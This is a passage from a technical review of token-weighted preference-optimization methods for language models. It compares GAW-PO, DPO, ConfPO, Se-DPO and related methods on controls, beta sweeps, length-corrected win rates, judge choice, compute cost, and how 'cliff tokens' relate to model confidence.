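Dutulescu and colleagues tested GAW-PO against a better control. They gave every rejected token a weight of 0.489, the average of the estimated weights, and left the chosen tokens at 1. GAW-PO still scored 2.1 points higher on average, so a weaker penalty on rejected responses does not fully explain its gains. However, more than half of that lead came from one coding benchmark, HumanEval+, where GAW-PO scored 75.4 and the control scored 62.4. Without HumanEval+, the average lead is 1.0 point.

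The HumanEval+ score may depend on something other than good credit assignment, because it also fell to 63.0 in the version of GAW-PO with two gradient clusters, where gradients still determined the token weights.

The random weights in this experiment ranged from 0 to 1, a wider range than GAW-PO's 0.27 to 0.73. A control that shuffled the estimated weights among the tokens of each response would match both their average and their spread. Even that control would not show that gradient alignment is necessary, because simpler properties such as position or token confidence might give similar weights.

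### The beta sweep

Dutulescu and colleagues also trained DPO and GAW-PO with seven values of $\beta$ from 0.2 to 0.002, at the same learning rate of $10^{-5}$. DPO did best near 0.02, where it was competitive with GAW-PO. At lower values it deteriorated sharply, losing almost all of its performance at 0.002. GAW-PO kept improving as $\beta$ decreased and had its best average, 47.8, at 0.002.

The small $\beta$ helps to explain DPO's collapse. When $\beta$ is 0.002, the total log-ratios of the two responses must differ by 1,000 to reach a margin of 2, so the pair factor barely slows the growing push on rejected tokens. A smaller weight on those tokens should therefore make training more stable.

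The equal-weight control supports this explanation. It scored 45.7 at a $\beta$ of 0.002, so most of the protection against collapse does not depend on choosing which rejected tokens to penalize less. Flex-DPO makes the same kind of change by using a smaller $\beta$ for the rejected response.

Lowering $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.002 raised GAW-PO's average by 5.8 points, about six times its lead over DPO in the main comparison. GAW-PO also beat DPO when each used its best $\beta$. But the sweep used only one learning rate, and DPO might work with a smaller $\beta$ if the learning rate were lower. Huang and colleagues trained with a $\beta$ of 0.005 and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, a tenth of the rate in the sweep. A fair comparison would tune $\beta$ and the learning rate together for each method.

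### Length, judges and computing costs

Correcting for length can change how methods rank. In *Se-DPO*'s AlpacaEval 2 results, TGDPO had a higher raw win rate than DPO, and SimPO had the lowest of the three. After the correction, SimPO had the highest of the three at 41.2%, followed by TGDPO at 40.1% and DPO at 38.2%. The paper's own method, Se-DPO, had a higher win rate than all three both before and after the correction.

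A token-weighting method can also affect response length directly. Saini and colleagues list frequent tokens for their three tokenizers, including the marker that ends a response. If ADPO masked this marker in training, the loss did not directly train the model on when to stop.

In Lai and colleagues' experiments, DPO made the model less likely to stop at the right place. The average answer grew from 9.5 to 17.8 tokens, and the rate of repeated four-word sequences rose from 1.0% to 4.1%. ConfPO's answers stayed close to their original length and were much less repetitive than DPO's. ConfPO's lower sycophancy scores may therefore partly reflect a weaker update that also did less damage to the model's answers.

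The choice of judge affected the size of the gaps more than their direction. On the Llama model, DPO beat ConfPO by 5.5 points according to GPT-4.1 and by 15.4 according to DeepSeek-V4. On the Qwen model, GPT-4.1 and the human expert ranked TD-DPO first, while DeepSeek-V4 ranked OTPO slightly ahead. GAW-PO's benchmarks avoid this dependence on the judge because they have checkable answers, but they do not measure whether people would prefer its responses in open-ended conversation.

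Some token-weighting methods may also have an advantage over plain DPO because they use more computation. TGDPO and the best version of TIS-DPO need additional DPO runs, and calculating GAW-PO's weights takes more computation than a training run. Training DPO for longer did not close the gap with TIS-DPO, but developers could also use the extra computation to try other values of $\beta$ and the learning rate.

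### Which tokens deserve more weight

The methods also differ in how they treat surprising tokens. ConfPO and TAB-PO (Fodeh et al.) favor low-confidence tokens. Se-DPO treats rewards at high-entropy positions as noisier, and GAW-PO keeps surprising tokens from dominating its chosen direction.

These positions are partly compatible because confidence and entropy measure different things. A token with a probability of 0.01 has low confidence, but if another token has the remaining 0.99, the entropy is only 0.056. If four tokens each have a probability of 0.25, confidence is also low, but the entropy is 1.39. ConfPO would probably select the low-confidence token in both cases, while Se-DPO's objection applies only to the second.

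The evidence for Se-DPO's position is also limited. Its measure of noise, the variation in a token's reward late in training, could include real learning. The link between entropy and this variation weakened for tokens with large rewards. Dividing the reward by the entropy, as the theory suggests, did not consistently work better than using either quantity alone.

The closest thing to a direct test comes from Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*. They looked for tokens that sharply reduce a model's chance of solving a math problem. From each position in a solution, the model wrote 64 continuations, and the share with the right answer gave an estimated success probability $\hat p_t$. A token is a cliff token if

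$$\hat p_{t-1} - \hat p_t > 0.1 + 1.645\,\mathrm{SE}_t$$

where $\mathrm{SE}_t$ is the standard error of the difference. A fall from 0.6 to 0.3 qualifies, but a fall from 0.6 to 0.4 does not. In failed solutions by Llama-3.1-8B on one benchmark, restarting just before the first cliff token led to the right answer 60% of the time, compared with 23% when restarting just after it.

Ko and colleagues then divided the cliff tokens by how certain the model was. In the "sampled-off" type, the model was uncertain and the sampled token was not the most probable one.

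| Type of token | Qwen3-8B, cliff tokens | Qwen3-8B, all tokens | Llama-3.1-8B, cliff tokens | Llama-3.1-8B, all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic (almost certain) | 47.9% | 69.1% | 22.0% | 66.8% |
| Uncertain first choice | 34.4% | 27.8% | 25.2% | 28.3% |
| Sampled-off | 17.7% | 3.1% | 52.8% | 4.8% |

Surprise helps identify cliff tokens, because sampled-off tokens are much more common among them than among tokens in general. But Qwen3-8B was almost certain of nearly half of its cliff tokens, and a rule that keeps only low-confidence tokens would usually miss those.

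Ko and colleagues also trained models with DPO on single tokens at these positions. Training on uncertain and sampled-off cliffs improved accuracy more than training on deterministic ones on three benchmarks. This does not mean that the deterministic cliffs mattered less, because a high-probability choice is harder to reverse. The logit gradient at a first diverging token has the same size whatever the token's probability, but the logit change needed varies. If the wrong token has a probability of 0.99 and the right one 0.005, their logits are 5.3 apart. If the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.3, they are only 0.5 apart, so a tenth of the change is enough.

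Microsoft used a similar technique to train Phi-4, a released model. The company built DPO pairs from single tokens at pivotal points in a solution, which puts the credit assignment into the training data and leaves the loss unchanged.

An experiment to settle the disagreement would have to vary certainty and relevance separately. It could train on four groups of tokens, which would be uncertain and decisive, uncertain and irrelevant, confident and decisive, and confident and irrelevant. Each group would need updates of the same size, its own tuned $\beta$ and learning rate, and several training runs. If uncertain tokens help only because they are easy to change, irrelevant ones should work about as well as decisive ones. If they help because they are more often relevant, only the decisive ones should work. If Se-DPO is right about noise, decisive tokens at low-entropy positions should work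 best.

The single-token experiment covers only the decisive groups. Finding decisive tokens by repeated sampling takes a lot of compute. Ko and colleagues used 4,047 GPU-hours for 1,610 solutions, or about 2.5 GPU-hours each. Structured outputs and pairs with minimal edits would take less, because their decisive tokens are largely known in advance.
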